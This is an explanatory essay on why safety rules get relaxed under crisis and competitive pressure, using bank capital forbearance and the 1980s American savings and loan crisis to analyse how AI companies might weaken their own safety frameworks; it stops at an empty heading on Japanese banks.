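# Why safety commitments weaken under competitive and crisis pressure: bank forbearance and AI safety policy

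## What forbearance is, and why rules are relaxed when they begin to bind

Forbearance is an authority's decision not to enforce a rule that someone has breached, or to change the rule or the measurement so that no breach appears. In ordinary finance the word means leniency in collecting a debt. Economists mostly use it to describe the conduct of bank supervisors, the public bodies that examine banks and can order them to raise capital, stop activities or close. Supervisors have often let banks keep operating after falling below the required financial strength. They have tended to do so in bad years, when many banks were in breach at once, even though legislators wrote the rules for those years.

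Companies that develop the most capable AI models have published safety rules for themselves since 2023, and governments have begun to legislate. Some of these rules have already changed, and outsiders often struggle to tell whether a change corrected a mistake or removed an inconvenient limit. Banking has a longer record of relaxed rules. Researchers have since calculated what leniency cost, and economists have explained why officials who fully intend to enforce a rule end up relaxing it.

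### Assets, deposits and capital

A bank takes deposits and lends the money on. Its assets are the loans and securities it holds, and its capital is what remains after subtracting what it owes. If borrowers default, the owners' capital absorbs the losses first, and depositors are safe until it runs out. Supervisors therefore require banks to keep capital above a certain share of assets. For example, a bank that starts with assets of 106 and deposits of 100 has capital of 6, which satisfies a rule that capital must be at least 5 percent of assets.

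| | When the bank makes the loans | After interest rates rise, at book value | After interest rates rise, at market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities | 106 | 106 | 95 |
| Deposits owed | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capital | 6 | 6 | −5 |
| Capital as a share of assets | 5.7% | 5.7% | below zero |

The last two columns describe the same bank on the same day. Book value here is historical cost, the amount the bank originally paid or lent. Fair value is the price at which it could sell the asset today. If new loans of the same kind pay 8 a year, a ten-year loan of 100 that pays 6 would sell for only about 87, but the bank can keep it on its books at 100. Thomson pointed out in *FSLIC Forbearances to Stockholders and the Value of Savings and Loan Shares* (1987) that American savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders, or "thrifts") did not have to recognize such a loss until they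 sold the mortgage or the customer defaulted. Book value can also understate a bank's worth, since a building may be worth far more than its purchase price and the accounts omit the value of long-standing customers. But when a bank's assets would sell for less than it owes, it is market-value insolvent, even if its accounts show it as solvent.

Without deposit insurance, depositors who suspected that a bank was insolvent would withdraw their money, and the bank would soon close. With deposit insurance, a public fund covers their losses, usually up to a limit, so they have little reason to leave. Brown and Dinç (2011) observe in *Too Many to Fail* that an insolvent bank can keep paying its old depositors with money from new ones until the government steps in. The supervisor therefore decides when the bank fails. It can order the owners to put in more capital, arrange a sale to a stronger bank,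 take the bank over, or close it and leave the insurer to pay the depositors. Each of these actions reveals a loss that has already happened.

### Three ways to relax a rule

Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, define capital forbearance as a failure to insist that recognizable shortages of owners' capital end quickly, through new capital, a government takeover or liquidation. (The FSLIC, or Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation, insured deposits at American thrifts.) DeGennaro and Thomson (1992), in *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, define it more narrowly as the authorities not enforcing the capital standard in effect on a given date, a definition that is easier to apply to data.

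Suppose a bank's books show capital of 4 percent where the rule requires 5. The supervisor can keep the rule but ignore the breach, lower the requirement to 3, or change how compliance is measured, for instance by counting more things as capital. None of these changes the bank's ability to absorb a loss. American thrift supervisors did all three in the 1980s. According to DeGennaro and Thomson, they cut the requirement from 5 to 3 percent of assets, adopted their own accounting principles that made the thrifts look healthier, and largely ignored the remaining standard after 1987.

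The forms of forbearance differ in how easily an outsider can detect them. Non-enforcement leaves a breach on file, and lowering a requirement leaves a dated amendment to the rule. After a change in measurement, the reported ratio meets the requirement, and an outsider has to redo the calculation the old way to find out what the ratio would have been.

An AI company's safety framework is its published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The safeguards might be tighter security against theft of the model, filters that block dangerous answers, or a delay to release or further training until protections are ready. Like a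 minimum capital ratio, a threshold is meant to oblige somebody to act when it is crossed, and it can be relaxed in the same three ways. The company can release the model without the safeguard, raise the threshold, or change the test that decides whether the model has reached it. Capability thresholds are weaker constraints than capital ratios for two reasons. Under a voluntary framework, the company that wrote the rule also judges whether it has complied, whereas a bank has an outside supervisor. There is also no agreed unit for measuring dangerous ability, which gives the company a lot of room to change the test.

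### Time inconsistency

The most influential explanation of forbearance is what economists call time inconsistency: the rule that is best to announce beforehand no longer looks best to enforce when the moment comes. This does not require weakness or bad faith. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a policymaker who knows exactly what each policy will do and wants only what society wants can still do worse by choosing the best action at each moment than by following a rule.

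Their example is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. But once the houses exist, the best policy is to protect them with expensive dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government then puts up the levees. If they had believed the government would not build levees, they would not have built houses there, and the levees would have been unnecessary.

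The two-period version of the argument is short. Let x₁ and x₂ stand for what people do in periods 1 and 2, π₁ and π₂ for the government's policies, and S for the social objective, which depends on all four. What people do in period 1 depends on both policies, including the one they expect later: x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂). What they do in period 2 is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that decides in period 2 treats x₁ as settled, and picks the π₂ for which

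∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself in advance would pick the π₂ for which

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour (such as building houses because people expect levees), multiplied by how much that behaviour matters to society. The term drops out of the calculation in period 2 because the houses are already built. The two conditions agree only if expectations do not affect behaviour or the behaviour does not matter. Kydland and Prescott stress that the period-2 government takes the whole future into account, so the failure is not short-sightedness. But the government has no reason to consider how expectations of its decision affected past choices.

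Mailath and Mester (1994), in *A Positive Analysis of Bank Closure*, applied the idea to banks. In their model, a bank chooses how risky its investments will be, and a regulator then decides whether to close it and pay off the depositors. Kahn and Santos (2015), in *Towards Time-Consistency in Bank Regulation*, summarise the result as showing that the best closure policy is time inconsistent, and add a simple model of their own. In it, a bankruptcy costs society a fixed amount X on top of the bank's shortfall, so a regulator facing a failing bank will cover the shortfall whenever it is smaller than X. The bank in the table is short by 5, so if its collapse would do 10 of damage elsewhere, rescuing it is cheaper at that point. The bank's owners know this in advance and borrow more than they otherwise would. As the damage from a bankruptcy grows, the bank moves towards funding itself entirely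 with debt.

Kahn and Santos find that capping the bank's borrowing, the obvious remedy, has the same defect. A tight cap makes the owners work harder to keep the bank sound, but once they have made that effort or failed to, the regulator would prefer a looser cap, because the public finds bank deposits useful. Kahn and Santos are also pessimistic about legal bans on leniency. They describe a cycle in which legislators ban a kind of rescue, regulators improvise a way around the ban in a crisis, often with the government's tacit consent, and legislators then ban the workaround.

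In an AI company, the early behaviour that matters would be that of its own staff. Managers who expect the company to waive a capability threshold have less reason to pay for safeguards in advance. If the model is then ready before the safeguards are, a waiver looks much better than a long delay.

### Gambling for resurrection

Waiting to close an insolvent bank can increase the losses, because its owners have a strong incentive to take risks in the meantime. The bank described earlier has assets worth 95 and insured deposits of 100. If the supervisor closes it today, the insurer pays out 100, recovers 95 and loses 5, and the owners get nothing. Now suppose the managers can move the money into a risky venture that will leave assets of 110 with probability 0.4 and 70 with probability 0.6.

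If the venture succeeds, the owners pay off the deposits and keep 10. If it fails, the owners lose nothing because their capital is already gone, and the insurer is short by 30. The owners therefore expect to gain 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the insurer expects to lose 0.6 × 30 = 18. The venture is a bad investment because it turns assets worth 95 into assets worth 86 on average. The owners should still want it, since an expected 4 is better than nothing. When the same bank had assets of 106, they would have turned it down because they still had capital to lose and would have been giving up a certain 6 for an expected 4.

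This is called gambling for resurrection. DeGennaro and Thomson describe how the government, by letting insolvent thrifts stay open, took over their losses and left the gains in private hands. Share prices offer some direct evidence that investors valued the arrangement. At the end of March 1985, about a month before supervisors moved in, the shares of Beverly Hills Savings and Loan in California had a market value of $19.2 million, while the owners' capital on its books was minus $58.1 million. Thomson interprets the difference as the price of an option on the thrift's future earnings. Hidden gains on its loans are unlikely to explain the difference, because its reported capital kept falling, to about minus $540 million by June 1986, even as interest rates fell.

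An institution with an incentive to gamble may not do so. Kane and Yu, who think forbearance was costly, cite a contrary study by Benston and Carhill, which found that many troubled thrifts did not pursue excessively risky strategies. The result in the example above also depends on the numbers chosen. If the venture had been good enough, waiting would have saved the insurer money, and that possibility makes leniency attractive to a hopeful supervisor.

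### The official's own interest

Edward Kane, the economist who did most to analyse the thrift crisis in these terms, dropped the assumption made so far that the supervisor wants what the public wants. In DeGennaro and Thomson's summary of his argument, a supervisory agency is an agent hired by taxpayers, but it also answers to politicians and their supporters, and its managers have careers to look after, so they can gain from a bet that is bad for taxpayers.

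Suppose an official will take all the blame for closing the bank today but expects to bear only a quarter of any later loss, perhaps because she may have left by then. Her share is 5 if she closes the bank and a quarter of 18, or 4.5, if she waits, so she waits. The public faces a loss of 5 if she closes it and 18 if she waits. She would close the bank only if she expected to bear more than 5/18 of the later loss, about 28 percent.

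One reason the share might be low is that regulators have careers to protect. Kane and Yu argue that lenient accounting let FSLIC avoid recording what the industry's losses were doing to its own fund, which protected the reputations of its top officials. Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor modeled reputation formally in 1993. In their model, the regulator privately knows how good it is at screening banks, and closing a bank may lead the public to think less of that skill. *Bank regulation and banking stability*, their later note on the paper, describes the result as a divergence between regulators and taxpayers that can distort closure policy. Martynova, Perotti and Suarez (2022) list further motives from the research since then, including elected officials' fear of losing office if too many banks appear to need help. Brown and Dinç's data support this motive, since governments in the emerging markets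 they studied were less likely to take over or close a failing bank in the second half of the electoral cycle.

Concealment alone does not show that an official is self-interested, though. Shapiro and Skeie (2012), in *Information Management by Bank Regulators*, model a regulator who cares only about the general good but finds public money expensive to raise. If she can raise funds cheaply, she puts capital into the weak bank. If she can't, and depositors still think well of the bank, she keeps quiet about its condition because the truth would set off a run. The thrift supervisors were in a similar position. Their insurance fund could not afford to close all the insolvent thrifts, and DeGennaro and Thomson conclude that the supervisors could not have acted decisively against many of them even if it had been in their interest to do so.

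### Too many to fail

A single failing bank usually has a buyer. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) models what happens when the possible buyers are failing too. The model has two banks, each lending to one of two industries. If one bank fails, the other buys it, and little value is lost because bankers run banking assets better than outsiders do. If both fail, only outsiders can buy the assets, so more value is lost. The regulator's best choice is then to rescue, provided that the cost of the public money is less than the value that would be lost in a sale to outsiders.

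Banks can anticipate that they may be rescued if they fail together, whereas a bank that fails alone loses everything. This gives them a reason to lend to the same industry, which makes a joint failure more likely. The incentive is stronger for small banks. A large bank benefits from lending to a different industry because it can buy a small bank cheaply if the small bank fails, but a small bank can seldom buy a large one. The regulator could remove the incentive by taking most of the shares in any bank it rescues, but owners left with too small a stake have little reason to run the bank well, which limits how many shares the regulator can take.

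Brown and Dinç tested whether governments behave this way, using data on the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging market countries from 1994 to 2000. Of 164 private banks, governments took over or closed 40, and other financial institutions bought 32. A bank that has been bought can no longer fail, and weak banks may be more likely to be acquired, so Brown and Dinç estimated the two kinds of exit together. They then tested whether the chance that a government would act against a given bank in a given year depended on the capital of the country's other banks, holding the bank's own capital and income fixed.

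Brown and Dinç found that as the health of the other banks rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the rate of takeover or closure rose by about 15 to 40 percent. The direction of this effect is persuasive because, if weakness in other banks were merely a sign of a weak economy, a bank surrounded by weak banks should fail more often, not less often. The result survived controls for growth, inflation, banking crises, loans from the International Monetary Fund and the size of the bank. It was stronger where the government ran a larger budget deficit, which suggests that money was part of the reason governments held back. Brown and Dinç found no sign that governments held back because other banks had lent to the failing one. Their data cover only takeovers and closures, so a government that quietly restricted a bank, or lent to it, counts as having done nothing.

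The same pattern can be explained more charitably. Kasa and Spiegel, in *The Role of Relative Performance in Bank Closure Decisions*, argue that a sensible regulator should go easier on all banks in a bad year, because poor results that are shared across the industry are probably due to bad luck, whereas a bank that lags its peers has probably been careless. Using records of more than 12,000 American commercial banks from 1992 to 1997, they found that closure depended on both a bank's own ratio of assets to liabilities and the average ratio in its home state. They regard Brown and Dinç's findings as consistent with their theory too. Closure data alone do not show which motive was at work, although the effects of deficits and elections are hard to explain as an attempt to reward careful management.

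### Competition between firms

Competition can weaken a rule even when nothing has gone wrong, unlike the pressures described so far, which all begin with a loss. In a simple example, two AI companies, A and B, each decide whether to keep a safeguard that costs 1. Customers are worth 12 in total, and the companies split them evenly if both make the same choice. If only one drops its safeguard, it releases its product sooner and wins customers worth 10. Each company without a safeguard causes expected accident losses of 2 to itself and 2 to its rival. The table gives A's result first, then B's.

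| | B keeps its safeguard | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its safeguard | 5, 5 | −1, 8 |
| A drops it | 8, −1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its safeguard, A does better by dropping its own (8 against 5). If B drops its safeguard, A still does better by dropping (2 against −1). B faces the same choice, so both drop and get 2 each, when they could have had 5 each by keeping their safeguards. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't include harm to the public, which would make the outcome worse.

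A company gains 3 by dropping its safeguard, whatever the other does, so an outside penalty of more than 3 for dropping it would lead both companies to keep theirs. The outcome also depends on how many customers a company wins by moving first. In this game it wins 4 extra, but if it won less than 1, both companies would keep their safeguards without any penalty. How much business a company loses by keeping a safeguard is an empirical question, and the companies best placed to answer it are also the ones that would like to drop the safeguard.

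A competitor clause, which makes a company's safety requirement depend on what rival developers do, deters rivals from dropping their safeguards only in some cases. If B is sure that A will drop its safeguard as soon as B does, B's payoff is 5 if it keeps its safeguard and 2 if it drops it, so the clause deters B and B keeps its safeguard. If B can drop its safeguard unseen, or never had one, the clause only allows A to drop its own.

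Banks also face competitive pressure, and forbearance adds to it by making business harder for firms that have kept the rules. Kane and Yu note that insolvent thrifts bid aggressively for deposits and risky projects, which narrowed the profits of sound thrifts.

Crisis pressure and competitive pressure call for different remedies. Enforcing a rule in a crisis does immediate harm, because the insurer has to pay, borrowers lose their bank, and buyers are scarce. Under competition, enforcing the rule helps rivals. Crisis pressure also tends to pass, while competitive pressure lasts as long as there are rivals. Binding every firm at once would relieve competitive pressure, because no firm could gain by dropping out. It would do little for crisis pressure and might make it worse, because an authority cannot bear to enforce the rule against every firm together when too many have failed. Money set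 aside to pay for closures does help in a crisis.

### Telling revision from forbearance

Some rules are bad and ought to change. A capital requirement may ignore the risk that matters most, and an AI capability test may fail to measure the ability it was designed for. The authority's sincerity does little to show whether a change is a correction of this kind or forbearance, because sincere officials are also subject to time inconsistency. An official who waives a rule is often right about what is best that day, so an outsider has to rely on observable evidence.

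1. Timing. The date of the change can be set against the date when somebody first breached the old rule, or was about to. A change from a period when nobody was near the limit is more likely to be a revision.
2. Direction. People who correct honest mistakes should find some limits too loose as well as some too tight. A series of changes that all loosen the rule needs another explanation.
3. Stated reasons. A reason for revision concerns the rule itself, and would convince someone far from the limit: the ratio does not predict failures, the test gives erratic results. Reasons that concern the cost of complying this year point to crisis pressure, and reasons that concern rivals point to competition.
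4. Advance provision. Leniency under conditions that the authority announced beforehand is part of the rule. Kasa and Spiegel's regulator announces before any bank has invested that it will be lenient in bad years. Its later temptation is to be stricter than promised, and close the unlucky banks before they can gamble.
5. The old measure. An authority that is confident of its new method can go on publishing results under the old one beside it, so that others can see how much of the improvement came from the method.
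6. The decider. A change carries more weight if someone who gains nothing from it had to approve it.

Timing is the easiest of these signs to check, but also the easiest to misread. Many rules get their first close examination when they begin to bind, so honest revisions will cluster then too. Whether revisions loosen or tighten a rule is weak evidence until there have been several.

Several pieces of evidence together suggest that lowering the capital requirement for American thrifts was forbearance. Supervisors cut it from about 5 percent of assets to about 4 in November 1980 and to 3 in January 1982, while high interest rates were destroying the value of the thrifts' mortgages. Thrifts were already failing to meet the requirement each time it was lowered. DeGennaro and Thomson report that policymakers hoped lower interest rates would bring the thrifts back to health. This was a forecast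 about the thrifts, and gave no reason to think the 5 percent requirement had been wrong.

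## American savings and loans, 1980 to 1989

In 1980 about 4,000 federally insured savings and loan associations held $604 billion in assets, mostly fixed-rate home mortgages. Savers could withdraw their deposits long before borrowers had to repay their loans, which did little harm while interest rates were steady. But in October 1979 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, set out to bring down inflation. The rate on three-month Treasury bills peaked at 16.30 percent in May 1981 and did not fall below 10 percent until August 1982 (Thomson, *The Cost of Buying Time*, 1993).

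Federal law capped the interest that thrifts could pay, so savers moved their money elsewhere. Congress then let thrifts offer competitive rates, and the industry's average cost of funds soon exceeded the average return on its mortgages, according to *Thrift Industry* (1987), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. A thrift that collects 8 percent on its mortgages and pays 11 percent on its deposits loses roughly 3 percent of its assets a year, so capital equal to 5 percent of assets runs out in less than two years. The industry made $781 million in 1980, then lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle* reports that 85 percent of federally insured thrifts lost money in 1981.

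### How the rules changed

Between 1980 and 1982, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board (Bank Board), which supervised the thrifts, cut their capital requirement from 5 percent of insured deposits to 3 percent. Commercial banks had to hold capital against total assets, a larger base. Congress supported the cuts. A 1980 law replaced the fixed 5 percent requirement with a range of 3 to 6 percent. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 dropped the range and required only adequate reserves in a form that satisfied the thrifts' insurer, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured deposits at commercial banks.

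Two older provisions that the Bank Board kept loosened the requirement further for new and fast-growing thrifts. The first based the requirement on a thrift's average deposits over five years. If deposits doubled every year from $10 million to $160 million, the average was $62 million, so a 3 percent requirement came to about 1.2 percent of current deposits. The second gave new thrifts 20 years to build up to the full requirement, so a thrift in its first year needed about a twentieth of 3 percent, or 0.15 percent. An investor with $2 million could start a thrift and have $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the year.

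The Bank Board also changed how thrifts measured capital. From September 1981 a troubled thrift could issue "income capital certificates", which the thrift insurer, FSLIC, usually bought with its own promissory notes. A thrift with assets of 99 and deposits of 100 could swap a certificate of 4 for a note of 4, then report assets of 103 and capital of 3, although nobody had put in any cash.

In the same month, the Bank Board let thrifts defer losses on assets they sold after interest rates had risen. A thrift that sold a mortgage of 100 for 80 could record the loss of 20 over ten years and carry the unrecorded part as an asset. Late in 1982, the Bank Board began to count any rise in the market value of a thrift's own premises as capital, called "appraised equity capital". Thrifts could therefore mark up their buildings to market value while leaving their mortgages at historical cost.

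Some of these changes can be defended individually, since market values are more informative than old prices. But the Bank Board used market values only where they made thrifts' finances look better. The FDIC history notes that the Board also adopted ordinary accounting principles where they were more lenient than its own.

### Supervisory goodwill

The most far-reaching change concerned goodwill, the amount a buyer pays for a company above the market value of its assets minus its debts. When a healthy thrift took over an insolvent one, it recorded the amount by which the insolvent thrift's debts exceeded the value of its assets as goodwill, and the Bank Board counted this goodwill towards the buyer's capital.

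In an example from the FDIC history, a failed thrift has a $100,000 mortgage paying 8 percent and $100,000 of deposits. At current interest rates the mortgage is worth $80,000. A buyer that pays nothing for the thrift takes on $100,000 of debt and an $80,000 asset, and records the $20,000 difference as goodwill. Because the borrower still owes the full $100,000, the buyer can also add the $20,000 discount on the mortgage back to income over the life of the loan, about ten years. The buyer has to write off the goodwill against that income. Before July 1982 it had ten years to do so, and afterwards up to 40.

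| | Goodwill written off over 10 years | Goodwill written off over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly income from the mortgage discount | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly charge for goodwill | $2,000 | $500 |
| Reported yearly gain, years 1 to 10 | 0 | $1,500 |
| Goodwill still on the books after year 10 | 0 | $15,000 |
| Yearly charge, years 11 to 40 | 0 | $500 |

Over 40 years the two methods give the same total. Under the longer schedule, though, the buyer reports $15,000 of gains in the first ten years, leaving aside interest paid and received. The capital this adds equals the goodwill the buyer has not yet written off. A thrift could therefore improve its reported earnings by buying insolvent thrifts.

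The insurer benefited too, because it no longer had to pay a buyer to cover the whole shortfall. Goodwill in the industry rose from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion in December 1983, when it made up 67 percent of capital under the Board's rules. Because the Board based enforcement on reported capital, it later had little basis for acting against a thrift whose capital consisted of goodwill.

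### The end of 1982, and what waiting bought

At the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with combined assets of $220 billion were insolvent on their own books, excluding goodwill and other intangible assets. A national commission estimated in 1993 that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but FSLIC had $6.3 billion.

In 1987, GAO thought that waiting for interest rates to fall had not been unreasonable in 1982, because rates tend to move in cycles. But as Thomson explains, a thrift gains less from a fall in rates than it loses from a rise, because homeowners can refinance when rates fall. The Reagan administration also had a budgetary reason to wait. It adamantly opposed spending cash on the thrifts, and the Treasury and the White House budget office pressed the Bank Board to use notes and other forms of forbearance that did not immediately add to the federal deficit.

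Interest rates did fall, and some thrifts recovered. GAO followed the 222 that were insolvent under ordinary accounting principles in December 1982. By September 1986, 65 had positive capital again, 80 were still insolvent, and 77 had closed, merged or been reorganized. Meanwhile, the number of insolvent thrifts across the industry had doubled to 445, even though 1985 and 1986 were good years for most thrifts. The newly insolvent included 186 of the 916 thrifts that had been barely solvent in 1982.

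By then the main problem was bad loans. Congress and several states had given thrifts wide new investment powers, and Congress had raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000. Thrift assets grew by 56 percent between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the rate at banks, and much of the money went to property developers. The FDIC history gives the example of a developer who needed $1 million for two years, at 12 percent interest and a 4 percent fee. The thrift would lend $1.28 million and pay itself the $240,000 of interest and the $40,000 fee out of the loan. The developer owed no payments until the loan came due, and the thrift could book the fee as income immediately. A thrift that kept making such loans could report profits for years before anyone learned whether the buildings would sell.

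The crisis eventually cost about $160 billion, of which federal taxpayers paid $132 billion. Subtracting the $25 billion from the total would not give the cost of delay, because the lower figure covers only thrifts that were insolvent on their books and rests on the commission's assumption that they owed 10 percent more than their tangible assets were worth. Edward Kane put the cost of covering the shortfall in the insurance fund at about $100 billion as early as 1982, and Thomson reports that Richard Pratt, a former chairman of the Bank Board, endorsed that figure before Congress in 1990. If Kane was right, much of the loss had already occurred before most of the delay began, although lower interest rates would later have reversed some of it at no cost.

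The $160 billion includes losses at thrifts that were solvent in 1982 or did not yet exist (nearly 500 opened between 1980 and 1986). Some of these losses came from the new lending powers and the property crash in the Southwest, and would have occurred even if the Bank Board had closed all 415 insolvent thrifts on time. The figure also has to be adjusted for when the government paid, since at 8 percent interest, $160 billion paid in 1990 is equivalent to about $93 billion in 1983.

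### Estimates of the cost of delay

A better estimate has to follow individual thrifts and compare what they eventually cost with what they would have cost earlier. DeGennaro and Thomson started with the 996 of 4,038 thrifts that failed the capital test at the end of 1979. They dropped 44 that closed or merged during 1980 and traced the other 952 to July 1992. The sample includes thrifts that later recovered, so the estimated cost of prompt action includes money that would have been spent on thrifts that turned out not to need closing.

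One study estimated each thrift's 1979 value by comparing what it earned on each kind of asset with the going market return. It found that only 55 of the 952 thrifts studied were solvent. It estimated that closing the rest in 1980 would have cost $8.36 billion, or $14.71 billion on the least favourable assumptions about when assets and deposits came due. The government later closed 361 of the thrifts directly, at a cost equivalent to $20.34 billion in 1980, more than double the main estimate for closing all the insolvent ones that year.

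That figure is probably too low in one respect, because DeGennaro and Thomson counted mergers as free. Another 103 thrifts in the sample had merged into firms outside it that later failed, at a cost equivalent to $12.06 billion, and some of that belongs in the total. But the December 1979 starting date pushes the figure up. Interest rates had further to climb, so closing thrifts then would have been cheaper than closing them in 1981 or 1982, when supervisors faced the choice on a much larger scale.

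Philip Bartholomew's 1991 study for the Congressional Budget Office estimated how much the government would have saved by closing thrifts as soon as they became insolvent. Henry Gonzalez, chairman of the House Banking Committee, had requested the study when regulators began to consider another round of leniency, according to American Banker's *Eased Regulations Doubled Cost Of the Thrift Bailout, Study Says*. It covered 1,130 thrifts that the government had resolved since 1980 or expected to resolve in 1991, which had been insolvent for an average of 38 months. Bartholomew used a statistical model of closure costs to estimate that prompt closures would have cost $61 billion in 1990 dollars, compared with $127 billion for the delayed closures, a difference of $66 billion.

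A sample of failures leaves out the thrifts that waiting saved. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter in American Banker defending the study against this objection, says that allowing for about 345 survivors lowered the estimate by only $1.5 billion. But this figure relied on a forecast that 70 percent of them would eventually fail. DeGennaro and Thomson add that the study ignored interest on money spent at different dates, which makes later closures look more expensive than they were. Even so, its ratio of about two to one is close to theirs, which came from a different sample and method.

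Neither study shows whether waiting was still a mistake later in the decade. The economist Lawrence White argued that by 1986 it was too late for the insurer to cut its losses by much. Benston and Carhill interpreted data from 1985 to 1989 as showing that forbearance had paid off for taxpayers. Kane and Yu used the same data to estimate the market value of every insured thrift at each year-end. They found 1,073 insolvent thrifts in 1985, with a combined shortfall of $31.8 billion. By 1988 the number had fallen to 705, but the combined shortfall had grown to $50.7 billion.

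Kane and Yu treated the shortfall as capital that the public was supplying to the thrifts' owners, and charged 20 percent a year for it, a rate they considered conservative for such risky firms. Waiting from 1986 to 1987 saved money on some assumptions, but waiting from 1987 to 1988 lost money at any constant rate of closure costs. Their conclusion that delay was expensive on average is plausible, but the amount depends heavily on the cost of selling a failed thrift's assets. If closure costs were 0.5 percent of assets, the insurer could have dealt with its whole caseload for about $50 billion in any of its last four years. Using the costs it actually incurred each year, the figure for 1989 was $242.8 billion, which Kane and Yu call unreasonable.

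These studies count what the government paid, but forbearance might still have been worthwhile if it had kept credit flowing. Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?*, tested this by comparing American states. He measured forbearance as the share of a state's banking assets in institutions with too little capital that supervisors had left open between 1984 and 1988. Supervisors might have been more lenient in states already in trouble, so he looked for differences in leniency unrelated to a state's prospects. One arose because some states had chartered savings banks in the 19th century. These were similar lenders, but their insurer, the FDIC, had more money and staff to close them. Another was how slowly the same supervisory district closed institutions in neighbouring states.

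States with more forbearance had a property boom and then a deeper bust. A state with forbearance one standard deviation higher grew about 1 percentage point a year more slowly after 1989. Average growth over the whole period was 3 percent. Any benefit to growth before 1989 was small and uncertain. A comparison of counties on either side of state borders showed a similar pattern in incomes.

One weakness of the study is that the lenient states' bust came just as the government was closing their thrifts and a national recession was beginning, so part of the damage may have come from ending forbearance abruptly. The data also start in 1984, two years after the policy became official, and don't include the cost of closing thrifts. Still, the results make it hard to defend forbearance as good for local economies.

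### Why resistance failed

The Bank Board was poorly equipped to stop this. In 1984 its examiners earned $24,775 on average, compared with $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired away the experienced ones. Until 1987 examiners had no authority to classify loans by the likelihood of repayment or to make a thrift set aside money for losses promptly. The Board generally had only five enforcement lawyers through 1984, so it settled cases on easy terms and pursued only the strongest ones.

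Examiners also lacked the power to act on what they found. They reported to Washington, while authority over the thrifts lay with the presidents of 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts owned. FSLIC did not offset this weakness because it belonged to the Bank Board, whose traditional task was to promote the growth of the thrift industry and home lending. The FDIC, by contrast, was independent of the agencies that chartered banks.

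The Bank Board tightened regulation after Empire Savings of Mesquite, Texas, failed in March 1984, having grown from $13 million to more than $300 million in two years. The Board restricted rapid growth, and in January 1985 it limited thrifts' direct investments, such as stakes in property projects, to 10 percent of assets unless they had permission for more. Later that year it moved its examiners to the regional banks to avoid federal limits on pay and staff. The industry, the administration and influential members of Congress fought the tightening, and some members had come to believe thrift owners' complaint that the regulators were heavy-handed.

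Lincoln Savings and Loan, in California, became the best-known case. Charles Keating's property company had bought it in 1984, and it had far exceeded the limit on direct investments. In April 1987 five senators, Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle, met the San Francisco supervisors who were examining Lincoln and questioned their treatment of the firm. Keating and his associates had given about $1.3 million to the senators' campaigns and political causes. The supervisors recommended a takeover the following month, but the Bank Board, under a new chairman, Danny Wall, took the case away from San Francisco and started again from Washington. Lincoln stayed open until April 1989, and its failure cost the government more than $2 billion. The senators could not give the Board orders, though, and the Board had its own reason for delaying a large failure.

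By April 1987 FSLIC had less than $1 billion in cash and short-term securities, against about $900 billion of insured deposits. GAO concluded that, with so little money, regulators might no longer have a choice about forbearance. The Bank Board had by then announced that it was unlikely to enforce the 3 percent capital requirement against well-managed thrifts in distressed regions if their capital was above 0.5 percent. It had previously helped thrifts appear to meet this requirement, and now it was openly exempting them. The industry bitterly fought attempts to refill the fund. Congress let FSLIC borrow $10.8 billion in 1987, but no more than $3.75 billion in any year. In 1988 the Bank Board under Wall dealt with 222 thrifts, mostly by offering buyers notes, guarantees and tax breaks, which cost more in the end than cash would have.

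### The 1989 reform act

The thrift crisis barely featured in the 1988 presidential election. Weeks after taking office, George H. W. Bush announced what Brumbaugh (1989) describes as a plan to remove at least 700 insolvent thrifts over the following decade. Congress passed the main parts of the plan in August 1989 as the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act.

The act abolished the Bank Board and FSLIC. It moved thrift insurance to the FDIC and supervision to a new office in the Treasury, and it required thrifts to meet capital standards at least as strict as those for national banks. A temporary agency, the Resolution Trust Corporation, took over the failed thrifts with $50 billion of new money. In Texas, where insolvent thrifts had been bidding up deposit rates, banks had paid at least half a percentage point more on deposits than banks elsewhere. By the end of 1989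 the gap had fallen to 0.08 points, which the FDIC history partly attributes to regulators finally having the money to take over insolvent thrifts.

The $50 billion was not enough. The Congressional Budget Office testified that the agency closed 155 thrifts between April and June 1990 but only 22 in the first quarter of 1991, as its funds for losses ran out. Its funding eventually reached about $105.1 billion, the Congressional Research Service (2008) reports. In 1991 Congress passed another law to limit supervisors' discretion to delay action.

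The 1989 act ended one of the old concessions by giving thrifts five years to stop counting supervisory goodwill as capital, which quickly pushed a number of them into or close to insolvency. Many sued, arguing that the government had promised them the goodwill treatment when they agreed to take over failing thrifts, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of three of them.

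## Japanese banks, 1990 to 2003

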